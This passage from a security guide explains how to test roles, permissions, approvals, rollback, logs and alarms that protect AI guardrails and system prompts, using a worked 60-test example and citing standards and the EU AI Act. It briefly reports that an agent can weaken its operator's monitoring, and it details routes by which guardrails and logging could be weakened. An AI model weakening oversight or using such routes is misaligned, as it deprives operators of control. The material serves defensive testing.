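SEAgent is also less strict than the name of its approach suggests. It allows any action that no rule covers. When a rule requires asking the user, one choice is "Always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent exception that takes priority over the other rules. An agent cannot add the exception itself, but an attacker could try to trick the user into approving it.

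Someone also has to maintain the labels and rules, so the safety question applies to that person's permissions too. If Ana's company kept its original role rules and let Guardrail Editors change SEAgent's labels, a stolen project administrator account would let her change those labels in the same two steps.

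## Testing roles and permissions on a running AI platform

A solver can prove that a policy forbids developers from editing a guardrail, but someone has to try the edit to find out whether the platform blocks it. Ordinary security tests often leave out such permission checks. NVISO's *Integrating Abuse Case Scenarios to Improve Authorization Testing* (2025) explains that testers tend to look for technical flaws such as SQL injection and overlook broken access control, which takes more manual work to find.

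### The procedure

The tester needs written permission from the platform's owner and an isolated copy of the platform. On the live platform, a test that unexpectedly succeeds could remove a chatbot's filters while customers are using it. The copy should have the same roles, access policies and organisation-wide policies as the original, with invented data in place of customers' records.

The test copy also needs its own store of prompts and policies, or a test could rewrite the live prompt. This separation is a basic requirement in *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, a chapter of an April 2026 draft standard from OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance.

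The test then goes as follows:

1. List the policy objects and every action that can alter each one.
2. List every identity that can reach the platform, and every type of credential it can use.
3. For each combination, write down whether the platform should allow the action.
4. Check that each credential works by making a harmless request that the platform should allow.
5. Try each action with each credential, and record the platform's answer and the reason it gives.
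6. After any success, check what changed and restore the copy before the next test.
7. Investigate every unexpected answer, fix the cause and test again.

The owners of the policy objects should supply the expected answers before anyone starts testing, because a team that decides afterwards can easily persuade itself that a surprising success was intended. The check in step 4 matters because if the tester's key has expired, the platform will refuse every request and the results will look perfect. Restoring the copy matters because one successful attempt can distort later results, for example by giving the test account a new role.

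### What to put on the two lists

Some of the most damaging changes go through a different service from the one that holds the setting:

| Policy object | Obvious changes | Changes that are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | Edit or delete it | Point the application to a weaker version, or detach the central policy that enforces it |
| Logging rule | Turn it off | Redirect the records, or delete them from storage |
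| System prompt | Edit it | Write to the database that stores it |
| Agent | Edit its instructions or tools | Replace the code of a function that it calls |
| Access policy | Edit it or grant a role | Add an owner or a credential to a more powerful account |

The list of identities should include employees in each role, service accounts, API keys and any accounts linked to them, AI agents, and emergency administrator accounts for use when normal sign-in fails. OWASP's *Testing for Bypassing Authorization Schema (OTG-AUTHZ-002)*, from an older edition of its testing guide, adds a visitor who has not signed in. Testing without signing in would have found the open endpoint at McKinsey. AppSec Labs' *Authorization Testing* also calls for two accounts with equal rights in different tenants, to check whether one customer can reach another's data.

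Agents belong on the list because, as OpenAI reported in October 2026, an agent can weaken the monitoring that its operator relies on.

A tester should ask the agent to perform the forbidden action and also try it directly with the agent's credentials. A refusal shows only how the model responded to one request, and a differently worded request might succeed. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP's 2026 guidance warns against relying on hidden context, such as a system prompt, as the only control on what an application may do.

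### A worked example with 60 tests

Suppose an insurance company runs a support chatbot on an AI platform. There are four roles: Support Agent (the chatbot's own role), Developer, Guardrail Editor and Security Administrator. The company wants to test five actions: editing the guardrail, turning off conversation logging, rewriting the system prompt, attaching a new tool to the chatbot, and granting a role. The platform accepts signed requests, short-lived tokens and long-lived API keys, so the number of tests is

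4 roles × 5 actions × 3 credential types = 60

The company's rules are as follows:

- Guardrail Editors may edit the guardrail.
- Developers may rewrite the prompt and attach tools.
- Security Administrators may turn off logging and grant roles.
- The chatbot may change nothing.
- Nobody may change a policy object with an API key.

The rules allow five combinations of role and action, each with two types of credential. Ten tests should therefore succeed and 50 should fail. These are the 12 results for editing the guardrail:

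| Role | Signed request | Short-lived token | API key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support Agent | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Developer | Refused | Refused | **Allowed, but should be refused** |
| Guardrail Editor | Allowed, as expected | Allowed, as expected | Refused |
| Security Administrator | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The other 48 tests give the expected answers, bringing the total to 59 out of 60. The one failure still lets an intruder with a developer's API key weaken the chatbot's filters. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* also says that a single missed check can be enough for an attacker.

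The platform refused the same edit when the developer used a signed request or a token, so the Developer role itself does not include the permission. The activity log lists the successful edit under a user who was not on the tester's list. Developers make their keys with a button in the web console. The button creates a new user for each key and gives that user a ready-made policy, which includes permission to edit guardrails. Amazon Bedrock creates long-term keys in much the same way. The security team had issued the other three keys by hand, with permission only to call models.

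The company replaces the policy on the user behind the key and bans the use of the button. The tester then checks four things:

- The platform refuses the original edit with the same key.
- The key can still call a model.
- A developer can no longer create a key with the button.
- All 60 tests give the expected answers.

The third check is important because the first would pass even if the button still produced powerful keys. The company also has to search the live platform for keys that developers made earlier, because correcting one user in the copy doesn't affect those keys.

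Sonrai Security's researcher used this kind of comparison between credentials to find the gap in Bedrock Mantle.

### When to repeat the tests

In this example, a new role would add 15 tests, a new action 12, and a new credential type 20. A program can run the tests from the table of expected answers, so rerunning all of them need not take much longer than rerunning some.

G5 Cyber Security's *OWASP Cheat Sheet*, a copy of OWASP's advice on automating authorisation tests, states that most authorisation problems appear after the first release, when developers add or change features and nobody reviews the permissions. Unit 42 advises companies to check permission boundaries before deploying any new agent.

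The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calls for security assessments at least once a year and after significant changes in its *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*. The gap in Bedrock Mantle shows why testing after changes matters more. AWS said the gap lasted 53 days, so a yearly test on a random date would have had about a one in seven chance of falling within it. A company that tested Mantle with every type of credential as soon as the service became available could have found the gap in the first week.

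### Testing approval, rollback, logs and alarms

The 60 tests show who can make a change, but not whether a second person has to approve it. To test an approval rule, the tester should try to:

- approve their own change
- propose a change with one account and approve it with another that they also control
- alter a change after somebody has approved it
- make the change directly on the platform, without using the approval system
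- switch off the approval rule

In Wang's account of LiteLLM's malicious version 1.107.0, the attacker satisfied a two-person approval rule with tokens stolen from two engineers. A platform cannot detect that one person holds both tokens, but it can require each approver to touch a physical security key. The tester can check this requirement by trying to approve a change with only a copied token.

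OWASP's draft requires review and approval of changes to prompt templates, agent policies and lists of permitted tools, even at the lowest of its three security levels. But it does not specify that the reviewer must be someone other than the person making the change. It explicitly requires a second person only before further training of a model, and only at the highest level. This seems too lenient for prompts and guardrails. A company should require a second person to approve changes to either, because they can affect every user within seconds.

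To test rollback, the tester records the copy's settings, then weakens a filter, rewrites the prompt and attaches a tool. The operations team restores the previous version, and the tester compares the result with the recorded settings. If the old prompt returns but the new tool remains, an intruder could still get in through it. The draft therefore requires a rollback to restore the model, its configuration and its safety models together.

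Restoring an old version of a policy is also a policy change. An intruder who cannot edit a guardrail might still be able to restore an earlier, weaker version, so tests of each role should include trying to restore old versions.

After each change, the tester checks that the logs show who made it, when, and the setting before and after. The draft requires these details at its middle level, in records that nobody can alter. To test whether the records can be altered, the tester tries to edit, delete and redirect them as each kind of administrator. The tester should turn off logging last and then check that the platform recorded that action too.

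**Alarms.** A manager should know about the alarm tests in advance, but the staff who respond to alarms should not. The tester makes each of the five changes once and measures how long the staff take to respond. An alarm for guardrail edits can miss changes made through other services, so the test should cover those too. If one account makes dozens of forbidden requests during the main test and nobody asks about them, the company's monitoring probably has a gap as well.

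### Protecting administrator accounts

An intruder who takes over a real administrator's account can pass every permission check, so these accounts need stronger protection than others.

For phishing-resistant sign-in, an administrator can use a physical security key or a passkey, which is a similar credential stored on a phone or computer. The device signs a challenge tied to the real site's address, so a fake sign-in page cannot reuse the response. A six-digit code isn't tied to a site, so an attacker can use one that an administrator types into a fake page.

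An older OWASP standard for web applications requires multi-factor sign-in for administrative interfaces at all three of its levels (*Other Access Control Considerations*), but requires resistance to phishing only at the highest (*General Authenticator Security*). Phishing-resistant sign-in makes sense for people who can change an organisation's guardrails.

To test how well administrator accounts are protected, an authorised tester looks for weaker ways to sign in. They try to sign in to a test administrator's account with a password and a code sent by text message, go through the account recovery page, and ask the help desk to register a new security key. They also copy a session token to another computer and check whether the service accepts it there.

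**Temporary elevation.** Administrators work with ordinary permissions and request more when they need them, perhaps for an hour. An intruder who steals the account at another time gets less. The tester tries a policy change before the hour begins, during it and after it ends. They should also try it afterwards with a token that the platform issued during the hour, because some services go on accepting a token until it expires. If the elevation lasts for time d and a token for time L, the extra permissions could last for almost

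d + L

If a 12-hour token is issued near the end of a one-hour elevation, privileged access can last nearly 13 hours. The tester should also create an access key or a new user during the hour and check the next day whether it still works. An hour would have been more than enough for the AWS intruder of November 2025, who created an administrator account in 11 minutes.

To test separation of duties, the tester tries to give one test user two roles that different people should hold, such as those for proposing and approving a guardrail change. If the platform refuses, the tester tries assigning the roles in the opposite order, and then through a group, since the platform might check only direct assignments.

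Emergency administrator accounts often bypass the usual sign-in and approval rules because people need them when the sign-in and approval systems are down. NHIMG, a trade site about the identities of programs and agents, recommends controlling emergency access like other privileged access. A company can hold a drill in which two authorised people sign in to the account, confirm that it works and check that its use triggers an alarm. They should replace its credentials afterwards.

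### What a clean result leaves open

Even if all 60 tests give the expected answers, each covers only one step, and an intruder can take several. The 60 combinations make 3,600 sequences of two steps and 216,000 of three, before counting steps such as creating a key or running code. In the earlier example, Ana became a Guardrail Editor through two role changes that the rules allowed, so tests of single steps would not have flagged either one. A tester cannot try every sequence, but can use a search for escalation paths to choose which ones to try.

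Testing also cannot fully cover identities that the vendor manages. A tester can run code under a default service account in the copy and see what its token can reach in the company's own project. They cannot list everything the account may do inside the vendor's systems, and they should not probe those systems without the vendor's consent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* suggests obtaining the provider's audit report and looking for gaps that matter to the customer. This is worth doing, but a general report may not describe the permissions of a particular service account.

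If a tester cannot set up a role, AppSec Labs sensibly reports it as untested instead of assuming that it is sound. A company can do the same for vendor-managed identities, so that nobody mistakes a blank cell in the results for a pass.

A test copy may differ from the live platform, where keys and temporary roles that nobody removed can build up over years. The tester can check for differences by comparing the lists of users, keys and role assignments on both, without changing anything. Even an exact match holds only for the day of the test, because an administrator may later grant a new role or the vendor may add permissions to a ready-made policy.

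### How common excessive permissions are

OWASP's rankings suggest that access control problems are common. OWASP ranked broken access control as the top risk to web applications in both 2021 and 2025, according to the identity company Auth0. OWASP's 2026 list for applications built on language models ranks "excessive agency" third, a category that includes agents with more tools or permissions than they need.

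OWASP (2026) says the newer list is based on thousands of real incidents. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity says that expert opinion and the incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity has an interest in that conclusion because it sells security for AI agents and supports the project. A ranking also does not show what share of companies or accounts are affected.

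Silverfort gives a more precise figure, reporting that about 99% of its customers' tenants had at least one powerful account, but some of those accounts may have needed every permission they had. To measure excess permissions, a researcher would have to compare the permissions accounts hold with those they use, or with those their owners meant to grant. A company that completes the tests above will have compared held permissions with intended ones on its own platform.

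### What current standards ask for

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is the most detailed of the current documents. Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, which include access control, agents and logging. A tester can check each requirement, for example whether an agent's credentials change on a defined schedule. OWASP recommends at least the middle of the standard's three levels for most production systems.

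In December, OWASP (2025) also published a list of the ten main risks for AI agents, including "Identity and Privilege Abuse", which covers confused deputies and agents that pass their rights to one another. *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a summary by the security vendor Aikido, lists the remedies as short-lived credentials, permissions limited to the task, a check on every action, and a separate identity for each agent. The 60-test method can show directly whether permissions are limited to the task and whether every action is checked.

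The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* calls for regular assessments and tells auditors to evaluate whether audits address access control and change management. It also tells them to confirm that somebody checked each fix after it was deployed, as the retest in the example does.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Testers can get ideas from it, but it does not set a standard to pass. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework helps organisations manage AI risks in general, but a company could follow it carefully and still not know whether a developer's API key can edit the company's guardrail. OWASP intends AISVS to supply the technical tests that such a framework needs.

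### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

These documents are voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires them. Article 15 of the EU AI Act will be binding, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires these systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

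An outsider who rewrites a system prompt through a flaw like the one in Lilli fits this description well. An employee whose role includes an unintended permission fits it less clearly, because the employee may not be a third party and does not need a software flaw. The general duty to provide appropriate cybersecurity may cover this case, but the article does not mention roles or permission tests.

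Other articles support parts of the procedure. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system against metrics set in advance before they put it on the market. Articles 12 and 19 require automatic logs, which providers must normally keep for at least six months if they control them. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match from certain remote biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, but it does not require two people to approve a weaker filter.

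None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets these dates:

| High-risk system | Requirements apply from |
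|---|---|
| Used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private company's recruitment tool from 2026 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years, even if any developer can edit its filters.
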